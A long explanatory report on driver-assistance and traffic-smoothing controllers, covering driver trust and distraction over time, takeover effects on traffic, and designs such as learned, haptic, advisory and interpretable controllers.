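#### A test of mental effort before and after

Strayer and colleagues also measured how much mental effort driving took, in test drives before and after the loan. A small device on the driver's arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention.

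| Road | Mode | Before the loan | After the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight highway | Automation | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Straight highway | Manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Winding mountain highway | Automation | 483 ms | 479 ms |
| Winding mountain highway | Manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |

At first, supervising the automation took more effort than driving. After six to eight weeks, most of that difference had disappeared on a straight highway, but it remained on a winding one. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity showed no significant change on either road.

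Strayer and colleagues interpret the faster responses on the straight highway as a decline in attention to driving, but they could also come from skill. An experienced driver doesn't have to think about every lane change the way a new driver does, yet is usually safer. The vibration test shows that supervising the car had become easier, but it doesn't measure whether drivers were still doing it well.

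### Why the averages can mislead

Changes in the averages may reflect who is still using a system as well as how each person behaves. Suppose ten drivers use the automation for equal amounts of time. Five careful drivers are distracted for 5% of that time and the other five for 25%, so the average is 15%. If the careful drivers stop using the system, the average rises to 25%, although nobody has become more distracted. Reagan and colleagues think something like this probably exaggerated the change in their first group, because some people tried the automation cautiously and then gave it up.

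Surveys have the same weakness. The Utah trust scores leave out the ten people who missed at least one survey, and people who had lost interest in the automation may also have been less interested in answering questions about it. Surveys of owners can be even more misleading, because owners chose to pay for the technology and may want to feel that they spent their money well. Volunteers are a better group to study, but someone who strongly dislikes driver assistance probably won't sign up to drive with it for two months.

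Novelty can skew the results in either direction. Curious people try a new feature often in the first week, so later use looks like a decline. Nervous people watch it closely at first, so ordinary attention later looks like complacency. Drivers are also getting used to the car and the cameras inside it. The Utah study helps separate these effects because it included days without automation. Drivers used their phones more as the weeks went by, both with and without automation, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two increases. At least some of the growing distraction therefore seems to come from familiarity with the car or from forgetting about the cameras.

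Drivers texted more with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when the researchers had told them to drive manually. A likely reason is that people turn automation off in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they also put their phones away. The Volvo researchers had no days of required manual driving to compare with, so they may have overestimated how much Pilot Assist increases distraction.

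The cars also changed. Volvo's updates made automated steering available on more stretches of road and made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Tesla's cars ran a dozen software versions during the study.

### When comfort is warranted

Trust is warranted when the driver's expectations match what the system does, including where it fails. Comfort can grow with or without that match. One driver may relax except behind trucks, having learned that the car brakes late there. Another may relax everywhere because nothing has gone wrong yet, which may just be luck. Both might raise their trust rating from 3 to 4 in a survey.

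How much a driver can learn from experience depends on how often the relevant events occur. A few weeks are enough to learn how a car accelerates or how large a gap it leaves, because these things happen on every trip, but serious failures are much rarer. As described earlier, Russell and colleagues recorded about one crash or near-crash for every 5,400 miles of partial automation. If such events happened at random at that rate, the chance that a commuter would see none in 900 miles, or about six weeks of driving, would be

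e^(−900 / 5,400) ≈ 85%

With a system twice as dangerous, a driver would still have a 72% chance of six weeks without trouble. Most drivers would have no trouble with either system and would feel equally comfortable, so they could learn very little from those six weeks about which one they have.

An increase in engagement over several months would be good news only if drivers were still watching the road. A driver who has gotten used to traffic smoothing and accepts a long gap leaves the controller on, and so does a driver who is reading a message and hasn't noticed the gap. Both help the traffic behind, but the distracted driver may not react when the sensor loses the car ahead, as the RAV4's sensor did on Interstate 24.

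Drivers in Utah showed some signs of adapting sensibly. They used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, although the researchers did not report whether drivers became more selective with experience. Over the weeks, the drivers agreed more strongly that they stayed focused on the road, but they also admitted to more activities unrelated to driving. These answers are hard to reconcile, and the video supports the second because it showed phone use increasing.

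### What the public thinks

Public attitudes to partial automation are also becoming more favourable. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in April 2026, draws on a national survey of about 2,000 people a year. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis covers licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it.

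Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 systems to prevent a crash rose, while trust in cars that drive themselves (Levels 4 and 5) declined. Between 20% and 26% of drivers each year said that Level 2 was the level they would be most comfortable owning, and this share grew over time. All the listed concerns about Level 2 became less common, but in 2025 many drivers were still very or extremely concerned:

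| Concern about Level 2 | Share of drivers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| It might malfunction | 47% |
| Drivers might rely on it too much | 44% |
| Lack of control over driving | 33% |
| It might be distracting | 30% |
| Confusion about how and when to use it | 25% |

For Level 5, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions.

The researchers also followed 316 drivers who answered at least once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Nearly half of those who had originally preferred no automation later chose a higher level, and 57% of those who had preferred full self-driving chose a lower one. Some of this apparent convergence on partial automation could come from careless answers, because people at either end of a scale can move in only one direction. The group is also not representative of drivers in general.

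The survey measures public opinion, which may differ from the opinions of experienced users. Many respondents may never have driven a Level 2 car, and the rise in trust could come from advertising or friends as well as from use. The AAA Foundation did not ask about trust in Level 1 systems such as ACC, the closest match to a smoothing controller. Its trust question was about avoiding crashes, which has little bearing on whether a driver would tolerate a car that goes slower than the traffic in the next lane.

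### What a longer test of traffic smoothing could show

The test on Interstate 24 lasted only five mornings, so it can't show how drivers get used to a smoothing controller over months. Its researchers named the short length as a limitation.

Several months of commuting could improve or worsen drivers' attitudes to a smoothing controller. Each time the controller slows the car for no visible reason, the driver can find out whether there was a queue ahead. A driver who experiences four such slowdowns on each morning commute will have seen 40 after two working weeks. If a queue followed 32 of them, the driver has good reason to wait the next time, even without an explanation of how the controller works. If a queue followed only ten, perhaps because the traffic data arrived late, the driver has equally good reason to press the accelerator.

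Drivers could grow more irritated over time even if the controller is usually right. A commuter who watches other cars fill the gap ahead every morning may tolerate it for a week and then stop using the controller. The month-long loans of ordinary cars can't show whether this happens, because those cars did not hold back to help the traffic behind them.

To find out how use and comfort change over time, researchers would need to keep the software fixed and lend the same people a smoothing controller for months, alternating it with ordinary ACC in randomly chosen weeks. They would have to count drivers who stopped using the controller as having an engagement rate of zero. Otherwise the average engagement rate would rise as people who disliked the controller gave up.

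## What takeovers cost the traffic behind, and controllers designed to reduce them

Effective penetration is the share of all vehicles whose controllers are active:

effective penetration = penetration rate × engagement rate

If 4% of cars carry a controller and drivers use it 60% of the time, the effective penetration is 2.4%, so about one car in 42 is smoothing traffic instead of one in 25. If each car takes up 20 metres of its lane, the average distance between active cars grows from 500 metres to about 830. That is more than the roughly 600 metres over which the RAV4 on Interstate 24 kept oscillations down.

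### Why the loss may not be proportional

Losing 40% of the active cars could reduce the benefit by more or less than 40%. The reduction would be smaller if the remaining cars could still damp most of the waves. It could be larger because drivers tend to take over in dense traffic, and a takeover can disturb the cars behind.

Suppose drivers have the controller on 80% of the time in flowing traffic and 30% of the time in stop-and-go waves. If traffic flows for 60% of the drive, the overall engagement rate is 60%, as before. But in the waves, the effective penetration is only 1.2%, or one car in 83.

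The studies of ordinary driver assistance described earlier found somewhat lower use in busy traffic, though the drop was smaller than in this example. *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2020) also reports that drivers prefer to switch ACC off in dense traffic and when changing lanes.

For its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA tested five cars with partial automation on congested Los Angeles freeways, at an average speed of about 21 miles per hour. The test drivers recorded a problem every 3.2 miles and had to intervene in 85% of cases, or about once every 3.8 miles. AAA did not repeat the test in light traffic, so the results can't show how much congestion raised the rate.

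The most common problem was a poor response to another car cutting in. In trial drives, other cars had cut in so often at longer gap settings that AAA used the shortest setting in every car that allowed it. A smoothing controller needs a long gap, so it would probably have this problem more often.

### How a takeover disturbs the cars behind

A driver who takes over usually changes speed. Varotto and colleagues measured this on a motorway near Munich at peak hours, using a car whose ACC worked down to a standstill. Speed fell significantly after drivers switched the ACC off and rose significantly after they overrode it with the accelerator.

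They also cite earlier road tests of a type of ACC that did not work at low speeds. When drivers switched it off, their average time gap to the car ahead shrank from 1.79 to 1.40 seconds, and their average acceleration fell from almost zero to −0.40 metres per second squared. Although they were braking, they got closer to the car ahead and had less room to absorb its next slowdown. Some of this braking would have happened anyway, since drivers often switch ACC off because the car ahead is slowing.

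Handing control back can also change the traffic. *Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions*, a simulator study, found that speed dropped after a sensor failure switched off the ACC, and that the time gap grew after drivers turned it back on.

Braking after a takeover can be hard in urgent cases. Wang and Zhou reviewed takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on the one ahead. In the next three seconds, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 metres per second squared, which is harder than Lichtlé and colleagues allowed their learned policy to brake. The peak exceeded 5 metres per second squared in 17% of these cases. The researchers had selected the set these cases came from for signs of danger, so braking in ordinary takeovers is probably gentler.

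Zhong and colleagues used their simulator experiment to estimate how far such a disturbance spreads. In typical examples, the car slowed sharply when the driver took over, especially if it had been accelerating out of a slowdown. They then placed five simulated human drivers behind the car and ran the simulation 3,000 times, both with the takeovers and with the automation left on, measuring how far each car's speed strayed from the steady starting speed. With takeovers, the disturbance was larger at the first car and grew much faster from one follower to the next.

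Part of the initial slowdown may come from the experiment itself. Drivers took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel, and a car loses speed until the driver presses the accelerator. A driver who overrides the system by pressing the accelerator would not cause that drop. The five followers were also simulated, so no one has yet directly measured how a voluntary takeover affects real traffic behind it.

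### A model of takeovers that spread

If a takeover disturbs the car behind, its driver may take over too. Li, Pu and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this chain reaction in *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic*. Varotto and colleagues point out that most models of how ACC affects traffic leave out takeovers.

In the model, a fraction γ of cars have no automation. The rest can switch between manual and automated driving, and the rate at which they do so depends on the car ahead:

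| Switch | Car ahead driven manually | Car ahead automated |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to automated | λ₁ | λ₃ |
| Automated to manual (a takeover) | λ₂ | λ₄ |

Each rate is a probability per second, so at a rate of 0.1, drivers wait ten seconds on average before starting to switch. The car then stays in its old mode for three more seconds, called the lockout, while the system checks that the change is safe. Each switchable car is therefore in one of four states: manual, manual but about to switch, automated, or automated but about to switch.

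The lockout makes this a semi-Markov model because a car's chance of leaving the lockout depends on how long it has been there. A car that has waited 2.9 seconds of a three-second lockout is about to leave, whereas in an ordinary Markov model the time already spent in a state doesn't affect the chance of leaving it. Li and colleagues approximate the lockout with a chain of 200 very short stages that each follow the ordinary rule, so they can solve the model with standard numerical methods.

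The model does not track which car follows which. It assumes that a driver's chance of being behind a manually driven car equals the share of such cars in the traffic, q:

q = γ + (1 − γ) × m

takeover rate = q × λ₂ + (1 − q) × λ₄

where m is the share of switchable cars that people are driving manually.

Takeovers lead to more takeovers because they put more drivers behind manual cars. Suppose the share of cars that are always manual, γ, is 0.2, and drivers take over at a rate of 0.9 per second behind a manual car but 0.1 behind an automated one. If half of the switchable cars are in manual mode, the share of drivers behind a manual car, q, is 0.6 and the takeover rate is 0.58 per second. If three-quarters are in manual mode, q rises to 0.8 and the rate to 0.74.

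#### From takeovers to throughput

Li and colleagues calculate throughput from the average time between one car and the next:

time between cars = time gap + standstill distance / speed

They assume a time gap of 1.0 second and a standstill distance of 5 metres for automated cars, and 1.5 seconds and 7 metres for manual ones. At 10 metres per second, cars are therefore 1.5 seconds apart under automation and 2.2 seconds apart under manual control, so a fully automated lane would carry 2,400 vehicles an hour and a fully manual one about 1,640.

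To isolate the chain reaction, they compared settings that had the same average switching rates but differed in whether the car ahead influenced switching. In the setting meant to resemble congestion, the average rates were 0.5 for takeovers and 0.1 for turning the automation back on. Even without a chain reaction, a switchable car would spend about 72% of its time in manual mode (13 seconds of an average 18-second cycle). When drivers behind manual cars were especially likely to take over, the manual share rose further and throughput settled at a lower level.

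When recorded freeway speeds replaced a constant speed, throughput differed between settings by at most about 100 vehicles per hour per lane, roughly 5% of what a lane carries in the example above. The effect was smaller in the setting meant to resemble free-flowing traffic, where most switchable cars were already automated.

Li and colleagues proved that the model has a state of balance, and they found in numerical checks that traffic returned to it from any starting mix, across a wide range of settings. The chain reaction from a sudden burst of takeovers therefore dies out in the model unless the conditions that caused the burst persist.

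#### How much this says about smoothing

Li and colleagues lacked the data to measure switching rates, so they chose rates to compare. At an average takeover rate of 0.5 per second, drivers leave the automation on for about two seconds before starting to switch it off. The Porsche drivers described earlier intervened once every 1.7 minutes, about one-fiftieth of that rate. Li and colleagues also assumed the influence of the car ahead, so their model can show what a chain reaction would do but not whether one happens.

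The chain reaction also requires many cars that can switch between a controller and manual driving. As γ, the share of cars without a controller, rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8, the range of throughput fluctuations fell from 120 vehicles per hour to 92 and then 47. If only 4% of cars carry a controller, γ is 0.96, and almost every driver is always behind a manual car. With the rates in the example above, the takeover rate could vary only between about 0.87 and 0.90, so one driver's takeover would hardly affect the next driver's decision.

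Automation in the model also works by packing cars closer together, whereas a smoothing controller works by keeping speeds steady. Speed is an input, so takeovers can't create a wave in the model. For a small fleet of smoothing cars, the disturbance that Zhong and colleagues simulated is probably a bigger problem than a chain of takeovers.

### How much smoothing is worth giving up

Designers can try to reduce takeovers by making the controller behave more as drivers would like, though it then smooths traffic somewhat less. As a rough guide, the total benefit is the effective penetration multiplied by the effect of each active car. If each active car has a quarter less effect, the total benefit stays the same when engagement rises by a third, such as from 60% to 80%. Avoiding the disturbance from each takeover would add to the benefit.

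Researchers have tried three approaches: a controller that drives more like its owner, a pedal that shares control with the driver, and a display that only gives advice. None of the studies measured both the engagement gained and the smoothing lost, so they can't show whether the gain from any of these designs would offset the loss on a real road.

### A controller trained to avoid takeovers

Zhong and colleagues trained an RL controller to follow the car ahead in a way that the driver would be less likely to interrupt. This requires a model of when people interrupt. Theirs treats distrust as evidence that builds up while the car drives differently from the driver:

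evidence now = evidence 0.1 seconds ago + d × U + noise

U = w₁ × gap difference + w₂ × speed difference + w₃ × expected lateness

The gap and speed differences are between what the automated car does and what this driver would have done. Expected lateness is how much longer than the target the trip would take at the current speed. All three are scaled to be comparable, and the weights add up to 1. The number d is how quickly the driver accumulates evidence, and the driver takes over when the total reaches a personal threshold.

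Suppose d is 1, the threshold is 40 and U stays at 0.2. Without noise, the evidence grows by 0.2 every tenth of a second, and the driver takes over after 20 seconds. If the controller halves U by driving more like the driver, the driver takes over after 40 seconds.

The researchers fitted the model to 44 automated drives in their simulator, 29 of which included a takeover. They estimated a range of plausible values for each parameter so that the simulated drivers would differ. The fitted weights suggest that most of a driver's evidence comes from one of the three differences.

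The model leaves out several things that matter over a longer period. Apart from the noise, evidence can only increase, so on a long enough drive every simulated driver whose car behaves at all differently will take over. Drivers never get used to the car or hand control back. The model also counts a gap 20 metres too long the same as one 20 metres too short.

#### The reward and the results

During training, the controlled car drove between a car that replayed a recorded slowdown and a simulated human driver. With the weights that the researchers chose, the reward was

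reward = −(U + 0.75 × R₁ + 0.5 × R₂ + P)

- U is the difference in driving style from the model of takeovers.
- R₁ compares the controlled car with the car ahead. It is the ratio of how far each strays from the steady speed, so a value below 1 means that the controlled car is damping the disturbance.
- R₂ is the same ratio for the car behind and the controlled car.
- P is a penalty of 5 for leaving no gap and another 5 for reaching 60 miles per hour, the speed limit.

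The terms conflict. Human drivers tend to amplify waves, so a controller that copied its driver perfectly would amplify them too. To damp a wave, it has to keep a different gap and speed than the driver would, which increases U and makes the driver take over sooner.

In 2,000 simulated drives, the learned controller had over 12% fewer takeovers than the one in the driving simulator, and 30% fewer than a controller fitted to data from real automated vehicles. Disturbances were also smaller for the controlled car and the cars behind it. When a simulated driver took over, speed tended to change more gently.

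No person has driven with this controller. The simulated drivers in the test had parameter values held back from training, but the car ahead followed the same recorded slowdown as in the original experiment. The results therefore show how the controller performs with different drivers, but don't show how it performs in different traffic. They also depend on the evidence model being right, because the controller's reward included the same quantity that triggered takeovers in the test.

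How much smoothing the controller gives up is unknown, because neither comparison controller was designed to damp waves and the researchers report no version trained without the U term. If a controller needed a gap of 100 metres to absorb a wave but its driver preferred 30 metres, it would be penalised for as long as it held the larger gap.

### A pedal that pushes back

Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, tested a design in which the driver never hands over control of the speed. A motor gives haptic (touch-based) guidance by changing how stiff the accelerator feels, and the driver can follow the guidance or push through it.

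The target speed comes from FollowerStopper, the hand-written rule from the ring-road experiment, so this is not a learned controller. The system works out where the accelerator should be, then sets its stiffness:

stiffness = normal stiffness + k × (actual position − target position)

The pedal becomes stiffer if the driver presses too far and softer if the driver presses too little. The constant k is 300 in the first case and 30 in the second, so the guidance against speeding up is much stronger than the guidance toward it. The researchers chose these values after pilot tests in which people did not notice the guidance when the two values were equal. They also dropped a similar system for the brake because it made people feel unsafe.

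#### Twenty-four drivers on a simulated ring

Twenty-four participants each drove three eight-minute sessions on a simulated circular road with 20 computer-controlled cars. They used ordinary pedals, the haptic pedal and full automation of speed, one per session in random order. Every session began with a traffic jam already in place. For the automated session, the researchers told participants to touch the pedals only if they thought the situation was unsafe.

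At the end of the haptic and automated sessions, the system stopped detecting the car ahead without warning, much as the RAV4's sensor did on Interstate 24. The automated car accelerated towards the car in front, while the haptic pedal only became softer.

| Result | Manual | Haptic pedal | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers whose jam remained at the end | 9 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
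| Speed variation across all cars | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Throughput | Baseline | No detectable change | Higher |
| Collisions after the sensor failure | Not tested | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The haptic pedal helped people clear jams, but some of the smoothing and all of the detectable gain in throughput were lost. Speed varied less with the pedal than with manual driving, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The difference in collisions was not significant (p = 0.07), but drivers kept significantly longer gaps with the haptic pedal after the failure.

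Participants rated both systems useful and satisfying, with no significant difference between them. The ratings are weak evidence that people would accept a smoothing car in traffic, because the automated car held a gap of about 6.5 metres at walking or cycling speeds, in a single lane where nobody could cut in.

Koerten and colleagues did not report how often people took over voluntarily, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the haptic pedal would reduce takeovers. In a sense, the pedal makes takeovers unnecessary, because a driver who wants to go faster can press harder without turning the guidance off. But a driver could then overrule the system for an entire commute while it stays on, so a useful measure of engagement would have to record how closely the driver follows the guidance.

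### Advice that allows for disobedience

With an advisory system, the driver does all the driving and a display shows a suggested speed. In *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained RL policies to give such advice and tested them with 16 people.

They began with an existing type of policy that holds each suggested speed for a fixed period, so that the driver has time to react. Its reward was simply the advised car's own speed, which could encourage tailgating. It could also jump suddenly from one suggestion to another. Hasan and colleagues kept this base policy but trained a second one to correct its advice:

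advised speed = base policy's suggestion + learned correction

The reward for the correction rises with the average speed of all the cars and falls with the average gap between them. It also falls when the advice changes a lot from one period to the next. The Interstate 24 controller limits speed settings for a similar purpose, but it uses a fixed rule, while this policy learns to avoid large changes.

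#### Training with imperfect drivers

The simulated drivers did not follow the advice exactly:

speed driven = advice from 2 to 6 seconds ago + personal offset + noise

The offset could be up to 7.5 metres per second in either direction. Suppose the best speed for traffic is 8 metres per second, and a driver habitually goes 2.5 below the advice. If a policy assumes that drivers obey, it recommends 8 and the driver goes 5.5, whereas a policy that has learned to allow for this driver can recommend 10.5. In a simulated example with this offset, the base policy did not adjust its advice, while the corrected policies recommended higher speeds.

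Hasan and colleagues also trained a personalised version, in which a separate neural network summarises the driver's recent behaviour and the policy receives this summary along with the traffic conditions. This brought no consistent improvement. The ordinary corrected policy could already respond to some of a driver's habits, because it received the car's actual speed each time it gave new advice.

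#### What people did with the advice

The participants drove in a simulator on a ring road with 39 other cars. The speedometer showed the advised speed as a green band. Each person tried the three policies with advice held for 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The table gives the averages for the 5-second and 10-second periods.

| Advice held for | Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Speed variation (standard deviation, m/s) | Workload (lower is better) | Usability (out of 100) |
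|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Base | 6.33 | 2.34 | 10.1 | 48 |
| 5 seconds | Corrected | 7.31 | 2.03 | 10.7 | 48 |
| 5 seconds | Personalised | 6.52 | 2.22 | 10.3 | 45 |
| 10 seconds | Base | 5.01 | 1.67 | 6.0 | 65 |
| 10 seconds | Corrected | 6.75 | 1.55 | 6.4 | 73 |
| 10 seconds | Personalised | 7.05 | 1.89 | 7.0 | 72 |

Drivers clearly preferred advice that changed less often. With the corrected policy, the longer period between changes reduced average speed by about 8%, but it also cut workload by 40% and raised the usability score by half. Speed also varied less, so drivers gained comfort without losing smoothness. With the personalised policy, average speed was higher with the longer period.

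Hasan and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over the base policy on a combined measure of speed and steadiness. Most of this comes from speed. The personalised policy with ten-second advice improved the most, but its speed variation was slightly higher than the base policy's. Average speed is still informative, because a car on a single-lane ring can't go faster for long unless the traffic does. But the study had no comparison trials without advice, so it doesn't measure how much better any of the policies is than ordinary driving.

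Participants particularly disliked speed changes of more than about 10 miles per hour, which made them want to ignore the advice altogether. They also disliked being told to drive slowly. One said of the base policy, "I feel like I was the one who was making this congestion." Another drove faster than recommended because the suggested speed seemed too low. These reactions may be stronger on a real road, where driving slowly can annoy other drivers.

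An advisory system has no automation for the driver to take over from, so the equivalent of engagement is adherence, or how closely drivers follow the advice. Even willing drivers react late and hold the speed imprecisely, so an advised driver probably smooths traffic less than an automated car would.

A controller can recover some of that loss by planning for drivers who ignore it. *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that recommends lanes to a simulated driver who obeys half the time. The system avoids advice that would leave the driver in a congested lane if the driver ignored it. The average speed was 31.0 kilometres per hour with this system, 29.6 with a standard reinforcement learning policy that treated disobedience as random noise, and 23.5 with the baseline.

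In both training set-ups, the researchers decided how simulated drivers would disobey. *Modeling Driver Behavior in Speed Advisory Systems* (2025) instead presents a model based on people's responses to speed advice in a driving simulator. The model updates during the drive, which improved its predictions most when the driver departed from the recommended speed. Its developers have not yet used it to choose the advice.

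## Whether understanding a controller makes people trust it and leave it on

Designers could also try to reduce takeovers without changing how the car drives, by making its controller easier to understand. Researchers call this interpretability, but they use the word for three different things:

- An inspectable policy is one that an engineer can read and check, such as a short set of rules.
- An explanation tells the driver what the car is doing, or why, through a display or a voice.
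- Predictable behaviour lets a driver with some experience of the car anticipate what it will do next, without any explanation.

A driver can learn to predict a controller that nobody can read, such as a neural network that always slows gently and leaves the same gap. If engineers replaced the network with a readable copy that gave exactly the same commands, the driver would notice no difference. A readable policy can affect takeovers only indirectly, for instance by helping engineers find a fault or write a truthful explanation.

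### From a neural network to readable rules

Some controllers are readable from the start because engineers wrote them by hand, like the one in the RAV4 on Interstate 24. The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018) gives a simple example, the rule that sets the speed of a simulated car with ACC:

1. if the radar detects no car ahead, aim for 55 miles per hour
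2. if it detects one, aim for the speed that gives a gap of two seconds
3. if the gap is less than 3 feet, aim for zero

Anyone reading this line can work out that the car will speed up if the radar loses the car ahead on a bend. A neural network has no such line. The largest networks in the traffic simulations in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had about 80,000 parameters, none of which means much by itself. To find out what such a network does on a bend, an engineer has to test it there.

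One remedy is to train the network first and then fit a decision tree to it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap exceeds 40 metres, that ends in an action. VIPER, the method introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), builds the tree in rounds:

1. Let the network drive in simulation, and record each situation and the network's action.
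2. Fit a tree to these examples, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Let the tree drive, and record the situations it gets into.
4. Look up what the network would have done in each of them, add these examples to the collection, and fit a new tree.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Letting the tree drive matters because a tree that brakes slightly late soon gets closer to the car ahead than the network ever did. If it had learned only from the network's own drives, it would have no examples of how to recover. *MAVIPER* (2022) gives the weight of each situation as

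weight = value of following the network − value of the worst available action

where value is the expected future reward. Suppose these values are 100 and 98 on an open road, but 100 and 20 close behind a braking car. The weights are 2 and 80, so the second situation counts 40 times as much, and a small tree can use its few questions where mistakes are expensive. An older method, DAgger, also lets the tree drive but ignores these values. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are significantly smaller.

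#### What readability costs

Paleja and colleagues measured the loss in performance in simulated mixed-autonomy traffic. On the single-lane ring, for example, the policy controlled one car among 21 simulated human drivers. The table gives the average reward, with the number of parameters in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a column.

| Policy | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-of-eight road |
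|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 121.7 (77,569) | 1,011.9 (83,458) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |
| Tree fitted once to the network's drives | 123.2 (94) | 503.2 (1,022) | 831.1 (766) |
| Tree fitted with DAgger | 121.5 (46) | 1,249.4 (122) | 1,113.8 (46) |
| Tree trained directly by RL | 121.9 (125) | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,088.6 (125) |

Making the controller readable hardly reduced its performance here, provided that the tree also learned from situations it had got into itself. The tree fitted only once lost half the reward on the multi-lane ring despite having 256 end points, which also made it hard to read. Ringer and Tokio (2026) point out in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that an interpretable policy has to be compact enough for a person to read and simulate.

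Trees had only a small advantage over the best neural network on the multi-lane ring. Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat neural networks by 33%, but they compare them with the average of three networks. The best network, with 3,266 parameters, scored 1,239.5, which is 3% less than the tree in the table. The policies also received the position and speed of every vehicle on the road, which no real car has.

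A tree can also be too simple in ways that the average reward doesn't show. In a simulation of Interstate 94 in Michigan, a tree with four end points and one input at each made 30 unsafe lane changes in ten drives. Allowing two inputs at each end point reduced this to zero but raised the reward by only 6%. More generally, *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, a 2021 paper on a rival method, notes that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the original policy well.

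For traffic signals, researchers have extracted formulas instead of trees. Ault and Hanna (2019), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, showed that a polynomial could approximate an optimised signal policy as well as a deep neural network. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, a large language model proposes formulas that score each possible green phase. A review step sends back any that break the rules of traffic control, such as a formula that gives a phase lower priority as its queue grows. A program then adjusts a constant for each phase at each junction to match the neural network's decisions as often as possible, and rates the result:

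score = share of decisions that match + e^(min(Δ, 0))

Here Δ is the relative improvement in travel time over the network. A formula that makes the same choice as the network 80% of the time but lengthens journeys by 10% scores 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70. Xie and colleagues extracted formulas from five kinds of learned controller and tested them in 35 combinations of road network and traffic. For most of the controllers, average travel time was slightly shorter with the formula than with the network.

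#### Whether people can follow the rules

Paleja and colleagues also asked 34 people to each calculate a driving policy's output by hand from given inputs, using a tree, a written description of the tree's rules, and a neural network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the description than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. But the survey was online, and nobody rode in a car under any of the policies. The results show that people can follow a small tree on a page, which a driver in traffic has no time to do.

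### Why an unexplained slowdown might lead to a takeover

The argument that drivers take over because they don't understand the controller is strongest when the controller acts on information they don't have. When the car slows for a queue the driver can't see yet, the slowdown looks like a fault. If the dashboard showed "queue in half a mile", the driver might wait.

Explaining a controller's actions to win a driver's trust assumes that the driver doesn't already know the reason, would accept it, and can take it in at a glance. It also assumes that the reason is true, which is doubtful when traffic data arrive minutes late.

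Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) interviewed the 16 people who tried learned speed advice on a simulated ring road, and report in *Lessons in Cooperation* that participants wanted advice they could understand. Some policies recommended a series of speeds that together were meant to produce a different, more effective speed, while others recommended the effective speed directly. The researchers advise designers to take the direct approach, but they did not analyse the policies separately, so the interviews can't show how much directness changed people's willingness to follow the advice.

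The participants knew they were testing a system for reducing congestion, but some did not understand how driving slowly could help and thought it was "causing a pile up". Explaining the mechanism might have helped them understand, but it would not have relieved the pressure one driver felt from the long line of cars behind.

### Experiments with displays, voices and buttons

The Federal Highway Administration tested whether drivers trust and use adaptive cruise control (ACC) more when they can see what it is tracking. Ninety-six drivers each drove a simulator for about 20 minutes, following a car travelling at a steady 50 miles per hour on a winding road. Forty-eight had ordinary ACC, and the other 48 had a simulated cooperative ACC, which supplements its radar with radio messages from the car ahead.

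Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) and cooperative ACC both lost track of the car ahead nearly 50 times per drive, mostly on bends. Ordinary ACC could then raise its set speed by up to 3.8 miles per hour at once, while cooperative ACC raised it by 1 mile per hour each second.

The researchers also divided each group at random between three displays:

- One showed only whether cruise control was on.
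- One added the word "TRACKING" in green or "NO TRACK" in red.
- One also showed video of the road, with a green box around the car that the system was tracking.

Avgousti's recent master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, compared spoken and written explanations. Thirty-six people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a simulated, fully self-driving (Level 5) car. Everyone took three rides in the same order: first without controls or explanations, then with two buttons, and finally with the buttons and explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead." Half heard the explanations and half read them. One button made the car more cautious for seven seconds. The other overrode the car's decision, making it stop if it was moving or keep going if it was stopping.

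Both experiments measured stated trust separately from what people did. The behaviour measured was braking to disengage cruise control in the first experiment and pressing either button in the second.

| Comparison | Stated trust | Takeovers or button presses |
|---|---|---|
| Three displays (Federal Highway Administration) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Ordinary → cooperative ACC (Federal Highway Administration) | Higher on all 25 questions, significantly so on 7 | 2.00 → 0.68 per drive |
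| Written → spoken explanations (Avgousti) | +0.25 on a 7-point scale, not significant | +1.06 presses, not significant |
| Other participants → those who liked the buttons (Avgousti) | 4.35 → 5.03 | 8.52 → 6.18 presses, not significant |

#### Gentler driving worked better than more information

In the Federal Highway Administration's experiment, changing how the car drove cut takeovers by two-thirds, while changing the display had no detectable effect. The rule for ordinary adaptive cruise control was simple enough to print in a few lines, and the researchers had warned drivers that the car would accelerate when it lost track of the vehicle ahead. Drivers still took over more often when it accelerated abruptly.

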